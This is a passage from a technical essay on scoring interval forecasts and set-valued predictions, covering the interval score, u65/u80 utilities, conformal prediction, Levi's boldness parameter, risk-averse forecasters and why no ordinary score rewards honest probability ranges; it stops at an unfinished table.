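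Casella and colleagues prevent the collapse to a point by replacing the fixed charge with a nonlinear function of width. One such charge for an interval of width *w* is *w*/(*w* + 1), which is always less than the bonus of 1. A forecaster whose belief is spread evenly over 4 units now expects a gain of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 from reporting all of them, compared with zero from reporting a point. However, this charge does not keep coverage constant. The best interval for a normal belief has about 94% coverage when the standard deviation is 0.2 and 99.9% when it is 10.

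Kabaila (2012), in *Note on a paradox in decision-theoretic interval estimation*, instead divides the width by the true standard deviation of the data. The penalty per unit of width then falls in proportion as uncertainty grows. With the standard prior for this problem, which is meant to add no information, the best answer is again the usual *t* interval. This fix is hard to use for scoring forecasts, because an evaluator who sees only the outcome does not know the true standard deviation. If she asked the forecaster for it, the forecaster could reduce the penalty by exaggerating it.

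Kabaila advises against using his loss more widely. He considers expected width and coverage too different to combine in a single linear formula, and prefers to minimize average expected width while never letting coverage fall below the required level.

The interval score avoids the collapse because its penalty for a miss grows with the distance of the miss. If the forecaster's uncertainty doubles, her typical misses from a point answer double in size, so the penalty for them keeps pace with the penalty for width. A fixed bonus does not scale with uncertainty, and it also makes the best report depend on the unit of measurement, because changing from dollars to cents multiplies the penalty for width by 100 and leaves the bonus unchanged.

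### Coverage pooled over many questions

Another common approach is to require 90% coverage over a series of questions and prefer the forecaster with the smallest mean width. The width criterion rules out answering nine questions in ten with the entire number line, but a forecaster can still reduce her mean width by concentrating her misses on the questions that would need the widest intervals.

Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions. Her belief is spread evenly over an interval of width 0.1 on each of 90 easy questions and over an interval of width 1 on each of 10 hard ones. Her honest 90% intervals have widths of 0.09 and 0.9, which average 0.171 over the 100 questions. She could instead report the full interval of width 0.1 on every easy question and a single point on every hard one.

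| | Honest intervals | Full intervals on easy questions, points on hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage on easy questions | 90% | 100% |
| Coverage on hard questions | 90% | 0% |
| Overall coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Mean width | 0.171 | 0.09 |
| Mean expected interval score (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.59 |

Her expected coverage is the same, and her mean width is almost half as large. The evaluator would conclude that she had become more precise, when she has stopped answering the hard questions. The interval score penalizes this because a point placed in the middle on a hard question misses by 0.25 on average, and the penalty is 20 per unit of miss.

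Mathematically, requiring a given overall coverage is equivalent to the fixed penalty per unit of width, with the same rate for every question, even though the evaluator never states a rate. To minimize total width at that coverage, the forecaster should add width wherever it adds the most probability. Each unit of width adds probability at a rate of 10 on an easy question and 1 on a hard one, so she covers the easy questions completely before she adds any width on the hard ones.

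Machine-learning researchers often use these two averages to tune and compare methods. *Tube Loss* (2024), for example, presents a way to train models that predict intervals, with an adjustable setting that trades overall coverage against mean width. If coverage on held-out data is well above the target, the user can change the setting to get narrower intervals. The model may still cover the hard cases, but the user can't tell from the two averages alone.

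The remedy is to measure conditional coverage, which is coverage computed separately for each kind of case. In the example, it would be 100% for the easy questions and 0% for the hard ones. An evaluator can do this only if she can tell the kinds apart and has enough cases of each. In *A Convex Loss Function for Set Prediction*, Bach (2025) applies the idea to training, using a loss designed to trade off the size of a predicted set against its conditional coverage.

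### Paying only for hits

Schlag and van der Weele (2009), in *Efficient Interval Scoring Rules*, keep the idea of a bonus for a hit but make its size depend on the width. Suppose everyone knows that the outcome must lie in a range of length *R*. If a forecaster's interval has width *w* and contains the outcome, she receives

(*R* − *w*)^((1 − γ)/γ),

and if it misses, she receives nothing. The evaluator chooses γ between 0 and 1, and a higher γ makes width cheaper. With γ = ½, the payment for a hit is simply *R* − *w*.

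They assume that the forecaster's belief has a single peak, so values become less likely farther from it. For any given width, she then does best to place the interval where it contains the most probability. Her report is therefore a most-likely interval, meaning that no value inside it is less likely than a value outside. It always contains a mode of her belief. Brehmer and Gneiting's modal interval has this property too, but here the forecaster also chooses the width.

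The interval also contains at least a share γ of her probability. To see why, take the case where γ = ½ and she cares only about her expected payment. Let *M* be the probability of a hit at her best width, and *f* the higher of the densities just outside the two ends. Extending the interval at that end by a small amount *d* would raise her chance of a hit by *fd*, which gains her *fd*(*R* − *w*), but it would also reduce her payment by *d* whenever she hits, which loses her *Md*. Since her width is the best one, the gain cannot exceed the loss, so *f*(*R* − *w*) is at most *M*. The values outside the interval have a total length of *R* − *w*, and with a single peak, none has a density above *f*. The probability of a miss is therefore at most *f*(*R* − *w*), which is at most *M*, so *M* is at least ½.

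The guarantee also holds for risk-averse forecasters, whereas the interval score elicits the two quantiles only from someone who minimizes her expected loss. But when γ is at least ½, a more risk-averse forecaster with the same belief reports an interval at least as wide, so an evaluator comparing two people cannot tell whether the one with the wider interval is more uncertain or more cautious. Schlag and van der Weele therefore also propose a truncated version that pays nothing for an interval wider than γ*R*. They call it efficient because no other rule of this simple type guarantees the same coverage with intervals that are never wider and sometimes narrower.

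The rule does not produce an interval with a known coverage probability. With γ = ½, a forecaster whose belief is spread evenly over the whole range reports half of it and has 50% coverage. If her belief is spread evenly over only a tenth of the range, she reports all of that tenth and has 100% coverage. Schlag and van der Weele prove that no rule that gives zero for a miss and the same score wherever the outcome falls inside the interval can elicit coverage of exactly γ for every single-peaked belief, even from a risk-neutral forecaster. Fissler and colleagues point out that Schlag and van der Weele began with a score that appealed to them and did not fully characterize the feature it elicits.

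The rule also does not always prevent a point answer. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a loss will be exactly 0 and spreads the other 40% evenly between 0 and 1. With γ = ½, her best report is the single point 0, which meets the 50% guarantee but excludes her mean of 0.2.

The evaluator's choice of range also affects which interval a forecaster reports. If her belief is spread evenly between 0 and 1, she reports an interval of width 0.5 when the permitted range is 0 to 1, but all of 0 to 1 when the permitted range is 0 to 2.

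## How should an answer that names several options be scored?

Discounted accuracy, which scores a correct list of *m* options as 1/*m*, does not reward hedging. Suppose a doctor considers two diseases equally likely. If she names both, she scores 0.5 for certain. If she tosses a coin and names one, she scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, which also averages 0.5.

If one disease has a 51% probability and the other 49%, naming both earns 0.5, while naming only the first earns 0.51 on average. Under discounted accuracy, a list's expected score is the average probability of its members, so no list has a higher expected score than the most likely option alone. Mortier and colleagues therefore call it pointless to use discounted accuracy to judge set-valued predictions.

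### A bet that leads to 1/*m*

*Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) derives discounted accuracy from assumptions about betting. A bookmaker accepts bets on single options only, and pays 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one. A gambler has a list of *k* options and is willing to bet on any of them but on nothing else, so he can pick one at random each time, with whatever frequencies he likes. The bets go on forever, and both parties care only about their average gains.

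The bookmaker can pay the gambler 1/*k* outright for any list of *k* options that contains the right one. The bookmaker may assume any frequencies for the right option within the list, so if the gambler favors some options, his worst case is that the right one is always the option he picks least often. He can guarantee himself the most by picking all *k* equally often, because he then wins 1/*k* of the time whatever the true frequencies are.

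The derivation also shows why hedging never raises the expected score, because a list scores the same as a random pick from it would on average. Zaffalon and colleagues illustrate the problem with two physicians. One always lists all *n* possible diseases, and the other always names a single disease but does no better than chance. Both average 1/*n*, although the first physician's list always includes the actual disease.

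The two physicians differ in how much their scores vary. The first earns 1/*n* every time, while the second usually earns 0 and occasionally 1. Zaffalon and colleagues therefore add a risk-averse decision-maker and apply a concave utility function to the discounted accuracy, so that each further gain is worth less than the one before. Any strictly concave function puts the first physician ahead, by a margin that depends on the decision-maker's preferences, which were deliberately excluded from the betting argument.

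This case for hedging is strongest when a single answer matters, as it does to a patient awaiting a diagnosis. A trader who makes many transactions a day cares about the total, and a guesser's luck evens out over that many. Zaffalon and colleagues show that with a logarithmic utility of the total score, the vacuous answerer's advantage over the guesser grows until the number of questions equals the number of options, then shrinks toward zero. Evaluators usually apply the utility function to each answer separately and average the results over a test set. This makes sense if each answer goes to a different patient, but much less sense if one person receives the total.

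### The u65 and u80 curves

Two utility functions have become common choices. If *x* is the discounted accuracy, they are

u65(*x*) = 1.6*x* − 0.6*x*² and u80(*x*) = 2.2*x* − 1.2*x*².

Both u65 and u80 give 1 for a correct single option and 0 for any answer that omits the correct option. A pair that contains the correct option scores 0.65 under u65 and 0.80 under u80. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) uses these two values as the ends of a plausible range. A footnote in *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* attaches the names to the wrong formulas, as setting *x* to 0.5 shows. In *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe the family that contains both curves as popular and still gaining attention.

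When there are only two options, an answer that names both always contains the right one, so it scores 0.65 under u65. Naming only the more likely option scores *p* on average, where *p* is the probability that it is right. Naming both is therefore best exactly when *p* is below 0.65, or below 0.80 under u80.

Zaffalon and colleagues chose a score of 0.65 for a pair that includes the correct answer, from a range of 0.6 to 0.8 that they considered reasonable. They noted that the F1 measure, a standard score in information retrieval, gives such a pair about 0.66. Which method scores higher can depend on the exact value. They compared naive Bayes, a simple classifier that always names one class, with a cautious version that names both when the training data are not enough to choose between them. On a standard two-class dataset, with between 5 and 150 training examples, naive Bayes was right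 in 59% to 65% of the cases in which the cautious version named both classes. With pairs scored at 0.65, the cautious version did at least as well throughout. At 0.60, naive Bayes would have been slightly ahead overall. Lopes de Souza and colleagues say that evaluators had no practical procedure for finding the right value for a given user, and they propose one.

### Why the best list is always the top *k*

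Mortier and colleagues study all scores that give *g*(*s*) points to a list of *s* options if it contains the right one, and 0 otherwise. The expected score of a list is then *g*(*s*) times the probability that it contains the right option. Lists of the same length have the same *g*(*s*), so the best of them contains the *s* most likely options. The best list overall therefore consists of the *k* most likely options for some *k*. With 100 options, the forecaster has 100 lists to compare instead of about 10³⁰.

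Suppose a doctor gives four diseases, A to D, probabilities of 40%, 26%, 24% and 10%.

| List | Chance of containing the right disease | Discounted accuracy | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | **0.400** | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| A, B | 66% | 0.330 | **0.429** | 0.528 |
| A, B, C | 90% | 0.300 | 0.420 | **0.540** |
| A, B, C, D | 100% | 0.250 | 0.363 | 0.475 |

Her best report names one disease under discounted accuracy, two under u65 and three under u80. If every correct list scored 1 regardless of its length, she would name all four.

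The payoff curve also determines how likely an option has to be to join the list. Under u65, adding B raises the chance of a hit from 40% to 66% but cuts the score for a hit from 1 to 0.65. This raises the expected score if B is more than 54% as likely as A, and here it is 65% as likely. C would have to be more than 39% as likely as A and B together, but it is only 36% as likely. For the commonly used curves, Mortier and colleagues prove that once an addition lowers the expected score, a longer list cannot do better, so the doctor can stop there.

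They also prove that if *g*(*s*) is below 1/*s* for some length *s* above 1, a list of that length is never the best report, however uncertain the forecaster is. A scoring curve meant to reward hedging must therefore lie above discounted accuracy.

Scores in this family treat all options alike. If D were a rare but deadly infection, the doctor might want to report A and D, but every such score would still rate A and B higher. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* noted in 2014 that no method existed for judging set-valued classifiers when some errors were worse than others. Tran and colleagues now propose a family of scores that gives partial credit for certain wrong answers while keeping the search for the best list fast. In one of their examples, a drone inspects crops and calls in an expert. An answer that names the wrong disease still has some value if it brings the right expert.

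### The same list from knowledge and from ignorance

An evaluator needs the payoff curve to infer what the doctor believes from the list "A, B". If these are the only two options, the list implies under u65 that the doctor gives each a probability between 35% and 65%. A person who knows that a coin is fair would report "heads, tails". Someone who has never heard of either player in a tennis match, and so gives each a 50% chance, would also name both. Zaffalon and colleagues wanted to reward classifiers for admitting that they do not know, but both of these answers earn 0.65, so the score does not distinguish ignorance from exact knowledge of the odds.

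Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace the difficulty to the belief itself, because a single probability distribution can represent randomness but not a lack of knowledge about the probabilities. They consider a forecaster who knows only that the probability of A is between 60% and 70%, that of B between 30% and 40%, and that of C at most 10%. Under u65, if the true probabilities are 70%, 30% and 0%, she should name A alone, which earns 0.70 on average against 0.65 for A and B. If they are 60%, 40% and 0%, she should name both A and B, which earns 0.65 against 0.60 for A alone. She has no best report because the better answer depends on probabilities she doesn't know. Ordinary scores fail to reward honest ranges of probabilities for the same reason.

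A coverage requirement is easier for her to meet. If the evaluator asks for a list with at least a 90% chance of containing the right option, she can name A and B, because C has at most a 10% chance. But a forecaster with exact probabilities of 65%, 30% and 5% would give the same list, so this request does not reveal ignorance either.

### Fixing coverage first

Conformal prediction is a widely used way to build lists that meet a coverage target. Suppose a program gives each possible class of a photograph a probability, and its user wants 90% coverage. She runs it on, say, 99 photographs that it was not trained on and whose classes she knows. She notes the probability it gave to the right class for each photograph and finds the 90th highest. If that value is 0.08, her list for a new photograph includes every class with a probability of at least 0.08. The list will contain the right class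 at least 90% of the time on average, provided that the new photograph comes from the same source as the 99.

This guarantee does not require the program's probabilities to be accurate. A poor program also reaches 90%, but it needs longer lists, so researchers compare conformal methods by list size. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) adds that lists should be shorter for easy cases than for hard ones. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues examine ten measures of size and related qualities in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (2016). Average list length is one of the measures they call "probabilistic" and compare to proper scoring rules, because the best method by these measures ranks the options by their true probabilities. Several traditional measures, such as the share of lists with more than one option, lack this property when there are more than two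 classes.

The comparison with proper scoring rules holds only if calibration has already fixed the coverage. Otherwise, empty lists would score best on average length alone. Coverage and average length together still do not make a single score. To rank a method with 90% coverage and three options per list against one with 94% coverage and four, the evaluator would have to decide how much coverage an extra option is worth.

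As with intervals, a method can have good averages and still fail on the hard questions. Suppose that 95% of questions are easy, with one option that has a 98% chance of being right, and the other 5% are hard, with 20 equally likely options. A program has the correct probabilities and runs the calibration step described above on a large sample. More than 90% of the right answers in the sample had a probability of 98%, so the threshold is set at 98%. The program then names the most likely option on every easy question and no options on the hard ones. Its coverage is 93%, above the 90% target, and its lists average 0.95 options, but it never gets a hard question right.

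Javanmardi and colleagues describe a remedy, adaptive prediction sets, which adds options in order of probability until their total probability reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 90%, it would list 18 of the 20 options on a hard question. Scoring each answer also prevents empty lists, because they earn nothing. Under u65, the best report on a hard question lists all 20 options and earns 0.08, while a guess earns 0.05 on average.

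### Adding imprecision to distance from the truth

Some classifiers report a whole set of probability distributions instead of a list. To compare them with each other and with ordinary classifiers, Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, convert every prediction into such a set and give it the loss

distance from the truth + λ × imprecision.

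The distance is −ln *q*, where *q* is the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives the right class. It is zero when *q* is 1. Imprecision is zero for a single distribution and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of classes, when the set contains every distribution. The evaluator chooses λ, and a higher value increases the penalty for imprecision.

Manchingal and colleagues tested the measure on three image datasets. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, for the six classifiers that make set-valued predictions. The row for complete ignorance follows from the formula.

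| Classifier | Accuracy | Distance | Imprecision | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 93.8% | 0.031 | 0.385 | 0.070 | 0.415 |
| CreINN | 88.4% | 0.058 | 0.596 | 0.118 | 0.654 |
| Evidential deep learning | 59.1% | 0.002 | 2.267 | 0.229 | 2.270 |
| *Complete ignorance* | – | 0 | 2.303 | 0.230 | 2.303 |
| Bayesian network (LB-BNN) | 89.2% | 0.243 | 0.166 | 0.260 | 0.409 |
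| E-CNN | 83.5% | 0.193 | 1.609 | 0.354 | 1.802 |
| Random-set network | 93.0% | 0.398 | 0.009 | 0.399 | 0.407 |

The ranking depends heavily on λ. The random-set network ranks last of the six classifiers when λ is 0.1 and first when λ is 1, though its lead over the Bayesian network and the deep ensemble is tiny. Evidential deep learning ranks third at 0.1 despite its low accuracy, because its sets are so large that they nearly always include a distribution close to the truth. At 0.1, a program whose output expressed complete ignorance about every image would beat three of the six classifiers.

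At λ = 1, complete ignorance receives the same penalty as giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. Discounted accuracy similarly gives the full list the same score as a random guess. When λ is below 1, the measure penalizes ignorance less than the even forecast, much as u65 scores the full list higher than the guess.

However, the measure can also reward people for claiming ignorance they don't have. Suppose a forecaster knows that the first of two options has a probability of exactly 80%. At λ = 1, reporting 80% gives her an expected loss of 0.50. If she instead reports a range of 70% to 100%, her distance is zero when the first option is right and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 when the second is. Her expected distance is then 0.24, and the imprecision adds 0.21, so her expected loss is 0.45. This matters more for training new classifiers, which Manchingal and colleagues plan to study, than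 for comparing finished ones, which they designed the measure to do.

They acknowledge that the results depend on how they convert predictions into sets, how they measure distance and imprecision, and their decision to add the two measures. E-CNN needs a value for every possible subset of the classes, which is computationally manageable for ten classes but was not for the hundred in CIFAR-100.

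## How much error should a unit of width be worth?

The weight λ that reordered the six classifiers determines how heavily the score penalizes imprecision relative to error. Every score that penalizes both contains such a relative weight, whether or not the evaluator chose it deliberately. In the interval score, each unit of width adds 1 to the penalty, and each unit by which the interval misses the true value adds 2/α.

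Lowering α from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the penalty per unit of error from 10 to 40. For a standard normal belief, the width of the best interval then grows from about 2.56 to 3.92. An evaluator who asks for 95% intervals out of habit is therefore treating one unit of error as equal to 40 units of width, perhaps without noticing.

### A rate taken from a decision

Sometimes the user's costs determine the rate. Suppose an electricity company must decide today what range of demand to prepare for tomorrow. Each unit of width costs 1 in reserve capacity, and each unit by which demand falls outside the range costs 10 in emergency measures. The company's total cost equals the interval score with α = 0.2, so it should ask its forecaster for an 80% interval. In general, α should be twice the cost of a unit of width divided by the cost of a unit of miss.

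The table shows the expected cost of the right and wrong levels when the forecaster's belief is standard normal.

| Interval the company uses | Expected cost if a miss costs 10 per unit | Expected cost if a miss costs 40 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (±1.28) | 3.51 | 6.35 |
| 95% (±1.96) | 4.11 | 4.68 |

Using the 95% interval when misses are cheap adds 17% to the cost, and using the 80% interval when they are expensive adds 36%.

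A miss can cost more on one side than on the other. The probability left beyond each endpoint should be 1 divided by the cost per unit of a miss on that side. If a shortfall costs 40 per unit and an excess costs 10, the company should leave 2.5% above its range and 10% below, which gives −1.28 to 1.96. If a unit of miss costs less than 2 on both sides, no reserve is worth its cost, and the best plan is a single point, the median. This assumes that costs rise in proportion to the miss. If any shortfall causes a blackout with a large fixed cost, no value of α reproduces the company's problem.

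### Information valued for its own sake

Many answers have no single user whose losses are known. The philosopher Isaac Levi offered a different basis for setting the rate between error and width in *Gambling with Truth* (1967), which treats choosing an answer as a decision with its own aims. Olsson (2006) explains in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* that scientists do make value judgments on this view, but these involve values such as simplicity and explanatory power, which do not reduce to practical ones.

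Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, argues that an inquirer should want both to avoid error and to gain information. If she cared only about avoiding error, her best answer would always be the one that excludes nothing, whereas a contradiction would be best if she wanted only information, because it excludes everything.

To combine the aims, let *Q*(*A*) be the probability that answer *A* is true, and let *M*(*A*) measure how much *A* leaves open, from 0 for a contradiction to 1 for an answer that excludes nothing. The information in *A* is 1 − *M*(*A*). If truth has weight *w* and information has weight 1 − *w*, the inquirer does best to choose the answer that maximizes

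*Q*(*A*) − *q* *M*(*A*), where *q* = (1 − *w*)/*w*.

Levi requires that no false answer be worth more than a true one, which keeps *q* between 0 and 1. He calls *q* the degree of boldness, so a cautious inquirer has a low *q*. *Q* and *M* add up over the options, so an inquirer can consider each option separately. She keeps it if its *Q* is greater than *q* times its *M* and excludes it if its *Q* is smaller.

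Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, considers a liquid that will turn red, white or blue, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Each color has an *M* of one third. With *q* = 0.3, a color needs a probability above 10% to be included, so the best answer is "red". With *q* = 0.2, the threshold falls to 6.7%, and the best answer is "red or white".

When *M* treats all options alike, this is the fixed penalty for width that could shrink an interval to a point. Levi's limit on *q* prevents this. Each excluded option has probability at most *q* times its *M*, and the *M*s of the excluded options sum to at most 1, so the inquirer's risk of error is at most *q*. With *q* = 0.2, her answer is at least 80% likely to be true.

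*M* can differ between options. An inquirer who values simple explanations can give them a low *M*, so that they stay in the answer even at a lower probability. Olsson objects more fundamentally that "red or white" does not answer the question of what color the liquid will be. In his view, it answers the more modest question of which conclusion is the strongest the evidence supports.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether practical consequences should affect the rate. According to the "argument from inductive risk", a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must weigh the consequences of being wrong. Levi replied that deciding what to believe is different from deciding how to act, and Henschen contends in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that the argument's defenders have not refuted Levi. In scoring, whether to count practical consequences depends largely on who will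 use the answer. The electricity company has no reason to prefer a philosopher's *q* to one based on its own costs, while the editor of a reference work cannot know the consequences for her readers. But Levi's theory only limits *q* to a range and lets the inquirer choose the value within it.

In *Full Belief*, Kyburg suggests that stakes might help to choose how much error a unit of width is worth. He argues that the ratio of the amount risked to the amount gained matters, not the size of the stakes. Suppose a drug has an 80% chance of being nontoxic, and a disease kills almost every child who catches it but hardly any pigs. Giving the drug to sick children makes sense and giving it to sick pigs doesn't, although more is at stake with the children. If nobody will face stakes more lopsided than 99 to 1, a statement with a probability above 99% can count as certain, because no available bet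 against it is worth taking.

### Units and scale

An exchange rate that suits one question can fail when the evaluator averages over many. One question in the *QuantSightBench* test asks for the silver market's supply deficit in 2025, in millions of ounces. An interval from 100 to 140 has a width of 40, but the same answer in ounces would have a width of 40 million and would determine almost all of the average. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) similarly warns that the average weighted interval score depends mostly on the targets with the highest absolute values. That can suit an evaluator who is counting deaths and cares about the national total, but it makes little sense for a mixture of ounces, dollars and percentages.

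Qin and Andriushchenko therefore apply the interval score to logarithms, and the score remains proper. The width becomes the logarithm of *u*/*l*, so an interval from 100 to 200 gets the same width penalty as one from 1 million to 2 million, and changing the unit of measurement doesn't affect the score.

Taking logarithms changes the relative penalties for errors. If the outcome is 100, an interval that ends at 50 misses by a factor of 2, while one that starts at 150 misses by a factor of only 1.5, although both are 50 units away. A hospital that pays the same for each missing bed as for each empty one should not use this scale.

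The logarithmic scale also fails at zero. A forecast of 0 to 5 deaths has infinite width, and if the outcome is 0, every interval that starts above 0 gets an infinite penalty. Negative numbers have no real logarithm, which would matter if the silver market had a surplus instead of a deficit. Adding 1 to every number before taking logarithms solves the problem at zero, but the score then depends on the unit again.

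Dividing each question's score by a reference width, such as the typical change in the quantity from one year to the next, works for zero and negative outcomes too. It doesn't change the forecaster's best report as long as the evaluator fixes a positive reference in advance. A reference based on past changes can't be used if the quantity has never changed, because it is then zero.

A reference that depends on the outcome is more dangerous. Suppose the evaluator divides the interval score by the true value, to express errors as percentages, and a forecaster thinks that value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 10. Her honest 80% interval is 1.9 to 9.1. But the division gives small outcomes more weight, so the report with the best expected score is 1.3 to 7.9, which contains the outcome only 74% of the time.

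A similar problem arises if the evaluator divides a forecaster's score by a benchmark's error on the same question. Questions the benchmark happened to get nearly right then count the most, so the forecaster has a reason to move toward the benchmark's prediction. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) describes dividing a model's score by the mean error of a benchmark model, which makes the result independent of scale. Averaging the benchmark's errors over many questions before dividing reduces the distortion, because no single outcome changes the divisor much.

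### Asking the user

If neither a decision nor a theory supplies the rate, the evaluator can ask the person who will use the answers. Lopes de Souza and colleagues propose a way to do this for classifiers that name several options. They use the family of scores that gives θ/*m* + (1 − θ)/*m*² to a correct list of *m* options and 0 to a wrong one. The family includes discounted accuracy, u65 and u80. As θ goes from 1 to 3, the value of a correct pair rises from 0.5 to 1, and the aim is to find the value that matches the user's preferences. The procedure has four steps:

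1. Take the middle of the range of possible values, which is 0.75 at the start.
2. From real test cases, build a small set on which a precise classifier and a more cautious one would have nearly equal total scores if a correct pair were worth 0.75.
3. Show the user these cases, with the right answers and both classifiers' predictions, and ask which classifier she prefers.
4. If she prefers the cautious one, a correct pair is worth more than 0.75 to her, and otherwise less. Discard the other half of the range and repeat.

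For example, suppose that on 20 cases the precise classifier is right 16 times. The cautious one names the right class alone 13 times, includes it in a pair 4 times and misses it 3 times, so it gives up three correct single answers to avoid one error. If each pair containing the right class scores 0.75, the cautious classifier's total is 13 + 3 = 16, and the two are tied. A user therefore values such a pair at more than 0.75 if she prefers the cautious classifier, and at less if she prefers the precise one.

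Lopes de Souza and colleagues tested the procedure on six standard datasets, four of tables (such as wine quality and heart disease) and two of images. A simulated user valued a correct pair at 0.60, and the procedure converged on that value every time. Each round required 4 to 12 cases. The researchers consider a dozen cases a reasonable burden, but the user would have to look at 32 to 42 over the five rounds they report.

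No real user has taken part in a test, and real users may be less consistent than a simulated one. Each reply permanently removes half the range, so a careless early choice would lead to the wrong value. The family of scores may also be too simple, because it treats all wrong answers alike. Lopes de Souza and colleagues point out that a user might prefer a long wrong list to a short one, because she can tell from its length not to rely on it.

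### Answerers who dislike risk

Risk-averse answerers will accept a somewhat worse average score to avoid a large loss, so the evaluator's rate does not have its intended effect on them. Under the interval score, the large losses come from misses. A risk-averse forecaster gives misses extra weight, as if they were more likely than she believes, so her interval contains the outcome more often than the evaluator asked for.

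Suppose her belief is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and α is 0.2. One measure of her attitude to risk is the certain loss she would accept to avoid a coin toss between losing nothing and losing 1. The table is based on exponential utility, a standard model in which this attitude does not depend on how much money she already has.

| Certain loss she would accept | Best report | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
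| 0.50 (risk-neutral) | 0.10 to 0.90 | 80% |
| 0.62 | 0.07 to 0.93 | 85% |
| 0.86 | 0.04 to 0.96 | 92% |

A forecaster who considers only the worst case gives the vacuous answer, 0 to 1, because any other report could incur a penalty greater than 1.

A cautious forecaster who reports a single probability shifts it toward one half. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, consider an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success and whose pay follows a version of the Brier score. An honest report of 75% earns him 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. A report of 50% earns him 75 for certain, which he prefers if he is risk-averse enough.

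An evaluator who knows the answerer's utility function can correct for it by setting payments so that their utility, rather than their amount, follows a proper score. She seldom knows it, so a rule that worked for every degree of risk aversion would be more useful. Liu and Saona prove that for a yes-or-no event and exponential utility, such rules are nearly trivial, even if an honest report only has to tie for best. Apart from some freedom for reports of exactly 0 or 1, the payment either is unaffected by the report or depends only on whether the outcome the answerer called more likely occurs. Under the second kind of rule, an analyst who believes 75% earns the same by reporting 60%, 75% or 90%.

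The proof starts with an extremely risk-averse answerer, who considers only the lower of a report's two possible payments. If some reports had a higher minimum than others, she would choose one of those whatever she believed, so all reports between 0 and 1 must have the same minimum. Two reports that pay this minimum for the same outcome must also pay the same amount for the other outcome, or everyone would prefer the one that pays more. So there are at most two different pairs of payments. If there are two, answerers with different degrees of risk aversion will all switch between them at a belief of one half only if the higher payment is the same in both.

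The theorem does not cover intervals, and it assumes that the report and the outcome determine the payment. Liu and Saona note that paying in chances to win a fixed prize can elicit exact probabilities. Someone who maximizes expected utility then wants the highest chance of winning, however much she dislikes risk.

The same idea works for intervals if the outcome has a known range. For a range of 0 to 1 and α = 0.2, the interval score never exceeds 10, so the evaluator can set the chance of winning at 1 minus a tenth of the score. If a forecaster's belief is spread evenly over the whole range, she wins with probability 91% by reporting honestly and 90% by giving the vacuous answer, so she has little reason to report carefully. If her belief is spread evenly over only a tenth of the range, honesty raises her chance from 90% to 99.1%.

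## Why can no ordinary score reward an honest range of probabilities?

A forecaster can conclude from her evidence only that the chance of rain tomorrow is between 0.3 and 0.6. The evaluator will see either rain or no rain, and wants a score that makes "0.3 to 0.6" her best report, ahead of every single number and every other range. No ordinary score can do this. An ordinary score is a single number that depends only on the report and the weather, and does not jump when the report changes slightly.

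### Comparing reports without a single expected loss

A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 50–70% has no single expected loss to minimize. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.5 is better than reporting 0.6 if the true chance is 50% and worse if it is 70%, and she cannot tell from her evidence where in the range the true chance lies.

Any definition of propriety for ranges therefore needs a rule for choosing between reports. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, allow any rule that meets two conditions. It must reduce to ordinary expected-loss minimization when the range is a single probability. And if one report's loss is no greater than another's whether or not it rains, the rule must allow choosing the first from the two.

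The second condition is hard to dispute, and it is enough to create the problem. If another report scores at least as well as the honest range whatever the weather turns out to be, the honest range cannot be the forecaster's uniquely best report.

### The proof for the Brier score

Every report has two possible losses, *a* if it rains and *b* if it stays dry. Under the Brier score, these are (1 − *p*)² and *p*² for a single number *p*. Suppose the evaluator scores single numbers this way and may assign any pair of losses to the range 0.3 to 0.6.

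The pair must not tempt forecasters who have exact probabilities, since they should report those. To see what this requires, let *p* = 1 − √*a*, the single number that loses exactly as much as the range if it rains. A forecaster who believes exactly *p* compares her honest report with the range. The two differ only in dry weather, when honesty costs her *p*² and the range costs *b*. If *b* were smaller than *p*², she would do better to claim an ignorance she does not have. So *b* must be at least *p*², which means that

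√*a* + √*b* ≥ 1.

But now the single number *p* does at least as well as the range in both cases. It loses the same amount in rain and no more in dry weather. The forecaster who really holds 0.3 to 0.6 has no reason to prefer her honest report to *p*, wherever in her range the true chance lies. (If *a* is greater than 1, the report 0 does at least as well as the range. If *a* is 0, the same argument applied to beliefs just below 1 shows that *b* is at least 1, so the report 1 does.)

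We can plot each report as a point, with its loss in rain on the horizontal axis and its loss in dry weather on the vertical axis. The single-number reports form a curve that bends toward the origin, running from (1, 0) for the report 0 through (0.25, 0.25) for the report 0.5 to (0, 1) for the report 1. If the evaluator gives a range a point below the curve, some precise forecasters will pretend to be imprecise. If the point is above the curve, some single number has a lower loss in both kinds of weather. If it is on the curve, the range has the same losses as some single number.

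Seidenfeld and colleagues consider a design that scores a range by whichever end turns out better. A forecast of 0.3 to 0.6 for rain receives the loss that 0.6 would receive if it rains, and the loss that 0.3 would receive if it stays dry. The vacuous answer, 0 to 1, would always have zero loss under this rule, so the evaluator adds a penalty for imprecision.

| Charge for imprecision | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry | √*a* + √*b* | Result |
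|---|---|---|---|---|
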